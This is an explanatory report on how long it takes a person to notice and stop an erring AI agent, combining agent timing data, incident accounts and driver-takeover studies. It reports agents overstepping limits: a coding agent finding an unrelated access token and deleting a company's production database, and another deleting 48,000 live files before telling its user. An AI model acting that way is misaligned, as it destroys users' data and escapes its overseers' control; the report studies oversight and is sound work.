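# Human reaction time and the work AI agents complete before a stop takes effect

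## What happens between an agent's error and a stop that takes effect?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model not only answers questions but also acts on a computer. It edits files, runs commands, sends messages and calls other services, often for minutes at a time without asking anyone. When an agent makes a mistake, it usually carries on, and the damage stops growing only when the agent finishes, corrects itself or is stopped by a person. Lawmakers rely on people being able to stop it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) quotes the EU AI Act's requirement that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure".

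Stop latency, the time from an agent's first wrong action to the last change it makes, determines how much damage the agent does. It is longer than the fraction of a second needed to press a button because it starts before anyone suspects a problem and can continue after the press.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program combines the user's request with its own instructions and sends the text to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the call, adds the output to the text and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer. Everything from the user's request to that answer is one turn, which can include hundreds of tool calls.

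An action is one operation that an agent carries out through a tool, such as a command, a click or a call to another service. An effect is a change that an action makes in the world, and one action can have thousands. In September 2026 an agent running on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'*. That is nearly 500 files a second, far too fast for a model to have picked them one at a time, so a small number of commands must have deleted them.

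Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, write the loop as a formula. Let $g$ stand for the goal and $\tau_{\leq t}$ for the trace, the record of everything the agent has reasoned, done and observed up to step $t$. The next action is then

$$a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, \tau_{\leq t}),$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy, its way of turning a situation into a choice. The person at the screen appears nowhere in this expression, so a stop has to come from outside it. Either the program that runs the loop breaks it off, or the person's message enters the trace and changes what the model chooses next. Claude Code offers both routes, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* shows that they differ in speed. Pressing Esc cancels the running tool call. A correction that the user types while the agent works has to wait until the running calls finish, and the model reads it before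 its next step.

### A wrong folder, second by second

This example and its timings are invented. A developer asks a coding agent to clear out a folder of old test builds. The agent picks the wrong path and starts deleting the folder that holds the live project. Each command deletes one subfolder and takes a second to run. The model then takes three seconds to choose the next command, so a new deletion starts every four seconds.

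At second 0 the agent runs the first delete command in the wrong folder. This is the error onset, the moment the agent takes its first wrong action. The developer is looking at the screen, but the lines scrolling past have the same form as correct ones. At second 18 she sees a folder name that doesn't belong in a list of old builds. Those 18 seconds are the notice time, which runs from error onset until a person realises that something is wrong.

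One odd line could be harmless, so before pressing stop she scrolls up, finds the command where the path went wrong and checks it against her request. At second 29 she presses stop. The 11 seconds since she saw the odd line are the response time, which runs from when a person notices a possible problem, or from an alarm if there is one, until they give the stop command.

By then the eighth deletion, of the largest subfolder, has been running for a second. The stop button in this imaginary product prevents any further step but doesn't interrupt a running command, so the command keeps deleting files until second 35. The take-effect time is the six seconds between the stop command and the agent's last effect.

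| Stage | From | To | Length | Commands completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice time | first wrong command | odd line seen | 18 s | 5 |
| Response time | odd line seen | stop pressed | 11 s | 2 |
| Take-effect time | stop pressed | last file deleted | 6 s | 1 |
| Stop latency | first wrong command | last file deleted | 35 s | 8 |

The eight commands are the overrun, the actions an agent completes during the stop latency. Because overrun counts actions, it is a poor guide to damage when actions differ in size. Suppose the first seven subfolders held 40 files each and the eighth held 3,000. The eighth command, which was already running when the developer pressed stop, would then account for 3,000 of the 3,280 lost files.

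Real users report much the same sequence. One of the 12 daily agent users whom Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed for *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* caught an agent "looking at the wrong folder" and had to stop the run. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), people who encountered an agent's error typically read the execution history from beginning to end before they corrected anything. This is a sensible way to find out what went wrong, but it adds to the response time in a live run.

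The start and end of the interval are matters of choice. Duan and colleagues date an error from its first appearance in the trace, and count misread instructions and unsupported assumptions as errors. By that rule the developer's clock would start a few seconds earlier, when the model settled on the wrong path. Starting at the first wrong action ties the clock to the moment when something outside the agent can change. The interval ends with the last effect because halting an agent and undoing its work are separate jobs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks whoever controls an agent's environment to revert the agent's effects when necessary, as well as halt the agent. The developer's losses stop growing at second 35, but she still has to get the files back.

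### Where the person stands

The notice time depends mainly on what the person is doing while the agent works. They may approve each action before it runs, watch live with the power to interrupt, or be away until something calls them or they check back. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) cites a finer scale with five user roles, from operator to observer. Participants in the pilot found it hard to interpret, so the team replaced it with a simple scale from close supervision to independent work. For timing a stop, the main distinctions are whether the agent waits for the person and, if it does not, whether the person is looking.

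An agent that needs approval halts at every request, so a slow decision only delays the work. Stop latency is negligible as long as the approver reads the requests, but many approvers do not. Of the 203 developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed, 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was still 61%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes such inattention to approval fatigue, which sets in after many clicks on "approve". Someone who approves a wrong command this way has to catch the error while the agent runs, as a person watching live does, but may not be watching.

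Products and users are also moving away from step-by-step approval. In Claude Code's current version, interactive terminal sessions start in a mode where a second model reviews most actions and blocks risky ones without asking the user. Even before that change, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets these two trends as a shift from checking each action beforehand to stepping in when something goes wrong.

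In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. In the real coding sessions logged in *SWE-chat* (2026), users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, but they pushed back after about 46% of prompts once the agent had finished its turn. Much of that pushback will concern taste or misunderstanding rather than damage, but a correction made after the turn cannot stop anything the agent did during it.

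Leaving the agent unattended is just as common as watching it, and often the same people do both. Ten of the 12 users whom Pu and colleagues interviewed often watched the agent to catch errors, and 11 switched to other work while they waited. Seven said they turned to their phones or social media. Users could not tell whether a run would take, in one user's words, "five seconds, or like an hour", which made it hard to know when to come back. If the developer in the invented case had left for ten minutes just as the first wrong command ran, her notice time would have been at least 600 seconds, and the other two stages would have added only 17 seconds to that.

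Sometimes nobody stops the agent. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the September deletion, describes a developer who had given Claude Code eleven recovery jobs. The first ten went well. In the eleventh, the agent had to rebuild a test copy of the project. The copy contained 614 folders that were really pointers to the developer's working files, and the agent followed them and deleted what it found. It did not tell the developer that it had broken something until the job was done. The developer took longer to notice the deletion than the agent took to complete it, so neither a fast reaction nor a good stop button could have helped.

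Stop latency therefore matters mainly when people are watching an agent work or are away from it. When someone reads and approves every action, the quality of their judgement matters much more than their speed.

### Why reaction time covers so little of the interval

In everyday use, reaction time means the delay between a signal and the press of a button. It is a fraction of a second because the person already expects the signal, knows what it means and has only one way to respond. In the folder case, the comparable delay comes at the end of the response time, between the developer's decision to stop the agent and her press of the button. It takes up less than one of the 35 seconds.

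An agent's mistake seldom triggers an alert. The evidence is somewhere in a running log, and the users in the study by Pu and colleagues mostly found such logs illegible. One said "I don't know what it's doing", and another regularly missed the moment when a run finished despite watching for it. People can also miss errors while paying attention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent whose work sometimes contained defects that raised no alarm, and they were often highly confident when they missed them. An alarm can cut the time to notice an error to however long the detector needs, but the person still has to work out what the alarm is about and whether to act on it.

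Reported incidents show failures at each stage. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents from two public databases by what broke down between the person and the system. In 152 incidents, nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people. In 60, the problem was visible but there was no meaningful chance to stop the action before it took effect. In 54 of those 60, the agent took the lead and people delegated, approved or observed. In 42 incidents, somebody tried to stop the system or hand control to a human, and the attempt failed. One incident can fall into several categories, and the databases include only incidents that became public, so these counts cannot show how often each failure happens in ordinary use.

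Incident reports mostly lack timing data. Wang and colleagues conclude that neither incident records nor the standard tests for agents cover the interaction in which these failures occur. Few studies time the whole interval, from error onset to last effect, for a person supervising an AI agent. Anthropic sampled 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code and sorted them by reason, but did not measure how long after an error they came. Many had little to do with errors, including 17% made because the agent was slow, hanging or excessive and 7% made because the user had already received enough help. Duan and colleagues do measure from error onset, but they count steps instead of seconds and look for the agent's own recognition of the error. Where this recognition was observable, it usually came about one step after the error. More than half of the 1,403 errors they studied (725) were resolved without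 outside help, often within a few steps, so a person who reads back carefully before pressing stop may find that the agent has already corrected the mistake.

Estimating stop latency therefore requires combining separate bodies of evidence. Studies of drivers taking back control of automated cars measure how long people take to respond to an alarm. Studies of people monitoring machines bear on how long an error goes unseen when there is no alarm, and product documentation and incident reports give some idea of what happens after the stop command. Adding these times together assumes that supervising an agent is enough like driving a car or monitoring a machine for the times to carry over. A driver who gets an alert can look up and see the road, while the developer in the folder case had to scroll back through a log to find out what she was looking at.

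## How fast do AI agents act?

A coding agent in everyday use completes two or three actions a minute on average, and closer to ten when it runs quick commands one after another. Agents that use a mouse and keyboard completed about one action a minute in a 2025 test, far fewer than a person does. A single action can have tens of thousands of effects, which is how agents working at these rates can wipe out a company's data in seconds, as news stories have described.

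### What a coding agent spends its time on

An AI agent works in a loop in which the model writes a tool call and the tool carries it out. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) timed both steps using logs of about 4,300 Claude Code and Codex sessions from the everyday work of 43 developers between September 2025 and June 2026. On average, the agent took 4.3 minutes to handle a user's request, calling the model 8.8 times and its tools 10.8 times, or about 2.5 tool calls a minute.

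Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The median step in the logs produced 214 tokens, including the model's reasoning. Codex wrote at a median of 61.3 tokens a second, so a step of that length took about 3.5 seconds to write. The first token took roughly 3.1 seconds to arrive, while the request crossed the network and the provider's servers processed the new input. A typical Codex step therefore took about 6.6 seconds before any tool ran. Claude's steps probably took a little less time, since Claude wrote 46.8 tokens a second and Codex 33.9 on a normalized measure that covers both products.

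The wait would be much longer if the model had to reprocess the whole session at every step. The median call carried about 119,000 tokens of history, but the provider caches the processed history, and only about 875 tokens were new. Most cache failures came after the agent had finished a request, while the person was reading, thinking and typing. There are few such pauses in the middle of a run, so an uninterrupted agent works at close to full speed.

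Tool times vary far more, from milliseconds to hours. Calls longer than a minute made up only 4% of the total but took 85% of all tool time. The average of 2.5 actions a minute is therefore a poor guide to how fast an agent is acting when someone needs to stop it. An agent that waits ten minutes for tests to finish lowers the average while taking no new actions. For Claude Code, Zhu and colleagues calculated tool time from the gap between a call and its result, so some of that time may be a person deciding whether to approve the call.

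Quick commands go much faster. If the tool needs one second, a typical Codex step takes 7.6 seconds, so the agent completes about eight steps a minute. The agents in the logs made 1.2 tool calls per step on average, so eight steps make nine or ten actions. The agent in the invented folder example was a little faster than typical, starting a new deletion every four seconds, because a delete command is short and quick to write.

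The wait for the first token limits how fast an agent can act if it makes one call at a time. Even if writing and tools took no time, a wait of 3.1 seconds a step would allow only 19 steps a minute. Doubling Codex's writing speed would therefore shorten its 7.6-second step only to about 5.9 seconds, raising actions per minute by some 30%.

Some of these actions can't do damage. Most of Claude Code's calls are to three tools, which run shell commands, read files and edit files. Reading a file changes nothing outside the agent, so a count of actions will usually overstate how many changes the agent made.

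### Agents that read a screen

Some agents cannot access files or run commands directly. They look at a picture of the screen, as a person does, and move the mouse or type. People do this quite quickly, averaging about 20 actions a minute (67.54 steps in 200.97 seconds per task) in the human trials for *OS-Omni* (2026), a test of agents on computers and phones. Their pace ranged from 13 actions a minute on Android to 32 on macOS, partly because they had to wait for applications to start and check that their changes had worked.

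In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) timed two open-source agents, Agent S2 and GTA1, on 39 desktop tasks. On a task to create a user account that could open only one folder, Agent S2 took 50 steps and more than 40 minutes, an average of more than 48 seconds a step. GTA1 took 54 steps and almost twice as long. In another task, an agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which the researchers estimated would take a person with basic computer experience under 30 seconds.

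Agent S2 spends most of this time planning and checking its moves. At each step it captures the screen, and a large model plans the next move from the picture and the history so far. A smaller model turns the plan into screen coordinates, the agent clicks or types, and the large model checks the new screen to see whether the move worked. On average, planning took 53% of the total time, checking 34%, and clicks and keystrokes 1.6%. In a 48-second step, that would be about 25 seconds to plan, 16 to check and less than one to click or type. Late steps can take about three times as long as early ones, because the large model receives the record of every earlier step each time.

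Agent S2 ran on GPT-4.1 and GTA1 on o3. Both models have long been superseded, so one action a minute probably understates the speed of current products. Agents were still much slower than people in a later test, *OSExpert* (2026). Human experts averaged between 11 and 48 seconds per task, depending on the kind of task, while OpenAI's Computer-Use-Preview model averaged between 240 and 361. Agents in general took 5 to 50 times as long as the experts. These times reflect both slow steps and unnecessary ones. Abhyankar and colleagues found that even the best agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as a task required. *Efficient GUI Agents*, a survey from September 2026, still cites their study for the finding that planning and checking take most of the time.

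A slow agent is easier to supervise. Someone watching Agent S2 would have had most of a minute between clicks, enough to read the screen and think. That time will shrink as models get faster, and there is already hardly any when a coding agent runs quick commands.

### Several actions at once

A model can ask for more than one tool call in the same step, and the program can then run the calls side by side. A coordinating agent can also hand parts of a job to sub-agents, each with its own loop. Both multiply the rate:

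$$r = \frac{60\,N\,k}{m + x}$$

Here $r$ is the number of actions per minute, $N$ the number of agents at work, $k$ the number of tool calls per step, $m$ the seconds the model takes per step and $x$ the seconds the tools take. If the calls run in parallel, $x$ is the time of the slowest one. With one agent, 1.2 calls per step, 6.6 seconds for the model and one second for the tools, the formula gives 9.5 actions a minute.

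The agents that Zhu and colleagues logged made one tool call in the median step and four or more in only about one step in a hundred. An agent that made four quick calls at every step would complete about 30 actions a minute. Screen agents could also speed up by grouping actions. Abhyankar and colleagues marked which clicks and keystrokes a person could carry out correctly from a single view of the screen, and an agent that grouped them would plan only once for several actions.

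Teams of agents raise the rate much further. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a middle level at which a developer runs several agents, each in its own copy of the project. At the top level, a coordinating agent works through a list of jobs continuously, and the developer steps in only when something fails. Ten sub-agents running only quick commands would complete about 95 actions a minute by the formula above. The team size is hypothetical, and real teams will often be slower because some agents have to wait for others.

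How much parallel agents add to the overrun depends on where the mistake is. If one of ten agents picks the wrong folder, the damage grows at the speed of a single agent because the other nine carry on with useful work, but it grows ten times as fast if the coordinating agent gives all ten a wrong instruction. Either way, the person has ten logs to watch, and people in the study by Pu and colleagues struggled to follow even one.

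### How long agents run between human inputs

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works on a turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. But the 99.9th-percentile length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and later fell somewhat. At 2.5 actions a minute, a 45-minute turn contains more than 110 actions.

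The number of actions per request is just as uneven. Half of the requests that Zhu and colleagues logged needed two tool calls or fewer, one in ten needed 30 or more, and one in a hundred needed 113 or more. A person who looks away at a random moment will probably miss few actions but will occasionally miss many.

Harder tasks tend to get less supervision. Anthropic sampled tool calls from customers who build their own agents on its models. Humans had some form of involvement in 87% of calls on very simple tasks, such as editing one line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones. Approving each action becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Claude Code partly makes up for this by asking its user for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

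Agents in other industries did less between human interventions, at least in 2025. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in production or in a pilot. Of the deployed systems, 68% carried out at most ten steps before a person intervened. The researchers recruited respondents mostly through events at Berkeley and their professional networks, and closed the survey in October 2025. They warn against reading their results as fixed rates for the whole field.

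A ten-step limit caps the overrun even if nobody has spotted the error, because the agent reaches a person after ten steps. A coding agent with quick tools takes about 76 seconds to complete ten steps, which include about 12 actions. The limit matters more because people are often away during these runs. Two-thirds of the deployed systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had agents that could work in the background. Some collected requests and ran them hourly or overnight.

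### One action, thousands of effects

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, the agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when a login credential did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups, Crane wrote.

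Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that there was one request, which ran immediately with no way to undo it. It gives no duration, so the nine-second figure depends on Crane's account. Crane also wrote that the backups had been deleted, while Abdelwahab wrote that the request had made them look unavailable and that Railway keeps separate copies at another site. PocketOS had its data back two days later, according to Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (2026). Railway has since changed its system so that a deletion requested this way can be undone for 48 hours.

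Before the database request, the agent had already done something questionable by looking for a token that nobody had told it to use. The search changed nothing outside the agent, so a person watching could have stepped in then. Crane gives no times for the search, but he writes that he alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. That is quick for someone who has just lost a database, but ten minutes is more than sixty times as long as the deletion took.

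A single action also did all the damage when Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in September. The fullest account is SecurityLab's *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (2026), a Russian report whose title begins "I broke something". The existing script could not refresh the test copy in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy, and that script followed 614 pointers into the developer's working files.

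The script's log recorded 55,550 deleted files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old copy and were meant to be deleted. The developer estimates that the other 48,218 were live project files. Over the reported 103 seconds, that is 468 live files a second, or 539 files a second including the old copy. The agent took two actions, writing the script and running it, and all the deletions happened during the run.

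Almost everything known about this case comes from the developer. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* (2026) is based on a Reddit post that has since disappeared. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* is based on the TechRadar article, so having several reports adds little to the evidence. SecurityLab notes that nobody has independently confirmed how many files were lost. A French headline, *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, uses the conditional "aurait supprimé" to mark the deletion as alleged.

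If the developer's figures are right, the agent completed one action in 103 seconds, or about 0.6 a minute, while the script deleted more than 32,000 files a minute. The agent took fewer actions per minute than a person clicking through menus. Cancelling the script halfway would have saved roughly half the files, provided that the cancellation ended it. The database request could not be interrupted this way once the agent had sent it.

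Actions that cannot be undone are rare overall. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls from its customers' agents, and 0.8% of them, or one in 125, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If such actions were spread evenly, an agent taking ten actions a minute would reach one about every 12 minutes, but their frequency depends on the task. An agent that answers customers' emails may take one at every turn, while an agent that edits code in a backed-up project may never take one.

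### Rates for a calculation

The table collects the rates in order of speed.

| Case | Actions per minute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Screen agent, 2025 | about 1 | measured on one task |
| Coding agent, average over whole requests | 2.5 | measured in everyday use, 2025–2026 |
| Coding agent, quick commands in a row | about 10 | calculated from measured medians, with one second assumed per tool |
| Person working at a screen | about 20 | measured, 2026 |
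| Coding agent, four quick calls in every step | about 30 | calculated; four calls in one step are rare |
| Ten sub-agents, quick commands | about 95 | calculated for an invented team |

A single coding agent takes 2.5 to 10 actions a minute in most situations. The upper figure is better for estimating an overrun, because an agent in the middle of a string of deletions is not waiting for tests. The rate for a team is the single-agent rate times the number of agents that share the mistake. The number of effects per action has to be estimated from the particular tool and its access, because an average over ordinary actions would not have predicted the 55,550 effects per action in the September case.

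## How long do drivers take to regain control of an automated car?

Drivers take about 2.7 seconds on average to act on the controls after an automated car asks them to take over or a hazard appears. Averages in individual experiments range from under one second to almost 20, depending on how urgent the situation is and what the driver was doing. Nearly all these times come from driving simulators, where the researcher decides when the alarm sounds. People supervising AI agents rarely get an alarm, and they have to read a written record rather than look at a road, so 2.7 seconds is far too low an estimate for most of them.

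### The takeover request

SAE International, which sets standards for the car industry, grades driving automation in levels. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road, ready to step in at any moment. At Level 3, the car also monitors the road, so the driver may read or watch a video and has to drive again only when the car signals.

A car issues a takeover request when it meets something it cannot handle, such as roadworks or missing lane markings. The request may be a sound, a vibration, an icon on a display or a mixture of these. The time budget is the time between the request and the point where the driver must take control. Takeover time runs from the request until the driver acts on the controls. In experiments that give no request, it starts at a critical event, such as an obstacle coming into view.

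Someone who watches an agent work, ready to interrupt, is much like a Level 2 driver, while someone who leaves it running until it calls them is closer to a Level 3 driver. Takeover time corresponds to the response time in a stop when there is an alarm, and to the notice time plus the response time when there is none.

### Hands on the wheel and control of the car

Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015), in *What determines the take-over time?*, proposed that drivers do two things in parallel after a request to take over. They return their eyes to the road, their hands to the wheel and their feet to the pedals, which gives them "motor readiness", and they take in the traffic and choose what to do. To test this, the researchers had 89 drivers in a simulator encounter a broken-down car with 4.9 to 6.6 seconds left before a collision. They sorted the drivers into risk groups by their eye movements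 during the automated drive. All the groups reached motor readiness equally fast, but the high-risk drivers reacted late and more often responded wrongly.

In 2016, Zeeb and colleagues tested 79 drivers in less dangerous situations and also measured how well they drove afterwards. Each driver sat in a real car inside a moving dome, with the road projected all around. The car drove itself at 120 km/h while the driver answered an email, read a news article or watched a video on a screen in the centre console. A control group of 11 had no other task. After about 11 minutes the lane markings faded in a curve, a warning sounded and a red steering wheel appeared on the screen. The driver had four seconds before the system switched itself off. Once it was off, a gust of wind pushed the car to the left, so the driver had to steer. Cameras recorded when the driver's eyes reached the road and hands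 touched the wheel. The simulator recorded when the driver switched the system off by steering sharply enough or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%.

Drivers put their hands on the wheel after about 1.5 seconds, and distraction made no measurable difference to that time. Distracted drivers also switched the system off about as quickly as the control group, but this result is weaker. More than a third of all drivers let the four seconds run out, and among those who acted in time, the video watchers took 3.0 seconds and the control group took 1.9.

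The groups differed more afterwards. Over the next ten seconds, drivers who had been reading the news strayed an average of 28 cm from the centre of the lane and video watchers 29 cm, against 20 cm for the control group. The readers and video watchers were holding the wheel as early as everyone else but had worse control of the car. Nobody crashed, and the groups were small enough that the experiment could detect only large effects. How distracted drivers felt was a poor guide to how well they controlled the car. They rated the video as the least distracting of the three tasks, and those who felt most distracted did no worse than the rest.

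In *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?*, Wintersberger, Green and Riener distinguish a "sufficient" handover, when the driver is physically able to drive, from a "full" one, when the driver also understands the situation. Most experiments measure only the time to a sufficient handover, and few measure the time to a full one because it is harder to observe. Researchers could measure it by when the driver has checked the road and mirrors, or when the steering steadies. The literature review in *Highly automated driving* also concludes that moving hands and feet is a minor problem compared with restarting perception and thought.

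Later in the same drive, the car slowed down for a lower speed limit about a kilometre before roadworks where its lane ended. In the control group, who had been watching the road, 36% of drivers took over before the request to do so, compared with between zero and 11% of the distracted drivers.

### What 129 studies found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combines the results of 129 studies, five of which used real cars, with 4,556 participants in total. Most studies tested several conditions, which gave 520 average takeover times. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Drivers who had to brake when a bright red stop sign appeared took 0.87 seconds on average. Drivers given a 60-second countdown took about 20 seconds, the longest average.

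The researchers analysed the data in three ways because each has a different weakness. They began by comparing pairs of conditions within the same experiment that differed in one respect, such as a phone in the hand or no phone. This shows cause and effect, but only 4 to 17 studies were available for each comparison. They then correlated 18 features of the experiments with all 520 averages. That uses far more data but mixes up causes, since, for instance, the more realistic simulators tended to have older participants. Finally, they fitted a regression model that estimates all the effects together and allows each study its own general level. Leaving out the terms for missing data and random error, it reads

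$$\ln T = 1.062 + 0.285L - 0.213A - 0.180V + 0.098S + 0.231H - 0.466U_h - 0.219U_m + 0.182R$$

where $T$ is the mean takeover time in seconds. Each letter on the right is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not: automation at Level 3 or above ($L$), a request with sound ($A$) or vibration ($V$), a task that occupies the eyes ($S$), a device in the hand ($H$), high or medium urgency ($U_h$, $U_m$), and other road users to take into account ($R$). Because the formula gives the logarithm of the time, the effects multiply. A device in the hand makes any takeover about 26% longer.

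The table shows what the model gives for a typical experiment and for the same experiment with one thing changed.

| Condition | Mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Typical: Level 3 or above, audible request, visual task on a fixed screen, high urgency, no other road users to consider | 2.15 s |
| Level 2 automation | 1.62 s |
| Vibration added to the request | 1.80 s |
| No visual task | 1.95 s |
| Other road users to consider | 2.58 s |
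| No sound in the request | 2.66 s |
| Device in the hand | 2.71 s |
| Medium urgency | 2.75 s |
| Low urgency | 3.43 s |

Unfavourable conditions together can triple the typical time. The formula gives 6.4 seconds for a driver who is holding a phone and gets only a visual request to take over, with traffic around and no great urgency.

Urgency had a strong effect in all three analyses. Within experiments, drivers with a long time budget took 1.35 seconds longer to take over than drivers with a short one. Zhang and colleagues explain that drivers can act faster than they see a need to. When they have time, people check their mirrors and adjust their seat first. That may also be why age had no consistent effect, although older people react more slowly in simple laboratory tests. Takeover time is partly a choice, so a measured average depends heavily on the deadline the experimenter set.

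Within experiments, using a handheld device added 1.33 seconds to takeover time, compared with 0.29 seconds for a visual task on a fixed screen. Drivers were one second faster on their second takeover, and about half a second faster if they could anticipate the request. They responded about 1.4 seconds faster to requests with sound or vibration than to purely visual ones, though that comparison rests on five or fewer studies.

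A later meta-regression of 51 studies, which relates each study's result to its conditions, also found shorter takeover times with an alert, by about 65%. Head-up displays, which project information onto the windscreen, went with times about 15% shorter. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, the meta-regression found longer times with urgent requests and in lighter traffic. The urgency result may reflect how the request sounds or looks rather than how close the danger is, but the two traffic findings cannot both be true in general. Shorter takeover times also went with harsher braking and steering and moderately more crashes. A fast takeover is often a sign that the driver had very little time, so it does not prove that the takeover was safe.

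### The slowest drivers

The average of 2.72 seconds is a poor guide to how many drivers would respond too late, because takeover times have a long tail of slow responses. Zhang and colleagues also found that the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual times vary, rises with the average (a correlation of 0.82 across 397 conditions). It was 0.24 seconds in the stop-sign experiment and 9.3 seconds in the 60-second countdown experiment. Conditions that slow the average driver therefore slow the slowest drivers by many more seconds.

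In one experiment, younger drivers who were reading when the request to take over came took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79 (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*). If their times followed a log-normal distribution, a common shape for data with a long tail, one driver in 20 would have needed 7 seconds or more, and one in 100 about 9.6 or more. These last two figures are estimates calculated from that assumption, but the assumption is plausible because it puts the average 12% above the median, the same gap Zhang and colleagues found in 14 studies that reported both.

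The slowest drivers probably take even longer in real traffic. Published averages leave out drivers who never reacted, and in a simulated emergency the collision limits how long a recorded time can be. Wintersberger and colleagues argue that the maximum or a high percentile matters more for safety than the mean. Zhang and colleagues decline to derive a safe time budget from their data, because accidents may come from extremely rare cases such as a driver asleep at the wheel.

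Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers recorded in real cars, less than half the average in Zhang's mostly simulated data. The people in those cars may have been watching the road closely, in which case we can learn little from this average about how quickly someone reading a novel would take over.

### Time budgets and the takeover buffer

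Since takeover time varies so much, car designers have to decide how early the car should alert the driver to take over. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles on the subject. Experiments commonly give drivers a time budget of seven seconds, and researchers recommended budgets ranging from 5 to 15 seconds, even though average takeover times were mostly between two and three seconds.

They propose setting the budget $B$ separately for each situation, as

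$$B = T + b$$

where $T$ is the takeover time the car predicts for this driver at this moment and $b$ is the takeover buffer, extra time that the designer adds on purpose. The buffer covers errors in the prediction and gives the driver time to steady the car. In ten studies with usable figures, the recommended budget exceeded the average takeover time by 6.00 seconds on average, while the takeover time itself averaged 2.65. More than two-thirds of a sufficient budget therefore came after the driver had first touched the controls.

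The six-second figure is rough because researchers can recommend only a budget they tested or say that the budgets they tested were too short. An experiment with budgets of 5 and 7 seconds led to a recommendation of at least 7, and one with budgets of up to 15 seconds led to a recommendation of 15. Researchers who tested budgets of up to 60 seconds chose 10 as a compromise between safety and efficiency.

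A longer time budget does not always help. Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which takeovers improve as the budget grows past the takeover time, level off, and then slowly get worse because drivers find an early takeover request inefficient or mistake it for a false alarm. They have not yet fitted this curve to data, and its peak probably varies with the driver and the situation. In one study, older people preferred a budget of 45 seconds to one of 15.

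### What the car does if nobody responds

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads without pedestrians or cyclists. It requires the system to give the driver enough time for a safe takeover, but doesn't set that time in seconds. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the system must request a takeover early enough to stop the car before that point even if the driver never reacts. For an unexpected event, it must request a takeover as soon as it detects the problem.

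The regulation does set times for a driver who does not respond. The warning has to become more insistent within four seconds of the request. If the driver still has not taken over, the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", but no earlier than ten seconds after the request unless there is a severe fault. It switches on its hazard lights and stops in its own lane, or in a safer place if it can change lanes, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². From 130 km/h, stopping at that rate takes at least nine seconds and 160 metres. If the car held that speed until the manoeuvre began, a driver who never responded would therefore travel for at least 19 seconds after the request. If a collision is imminent, the car has to brake or swerve on its own.

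Ten seconds is generous compared with the times measured in the experiments. By the log-normal estimate for the drivers who were reading, fewer than one in 100 would still not have acted by then. The regulation also limits how disengaged the driver can become. The car must issue a request if the driver leaves the seat for more than one second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also check for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or head movements, and warn a driver who seems unavailable. If the warning lasts 15 seconds, the car must issue a request. When any request starts, the car's own screens must stop showing films and other entertainment.

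### Do driving times carry over to AI agents?

Like a driver looking up from a film, a developer looking up from her phone has to take charge of a process that continued without her. Both can make the first physical movement long before they understand what has happened. Most of the differences between the two cases suggest that an agent's user will be slower.

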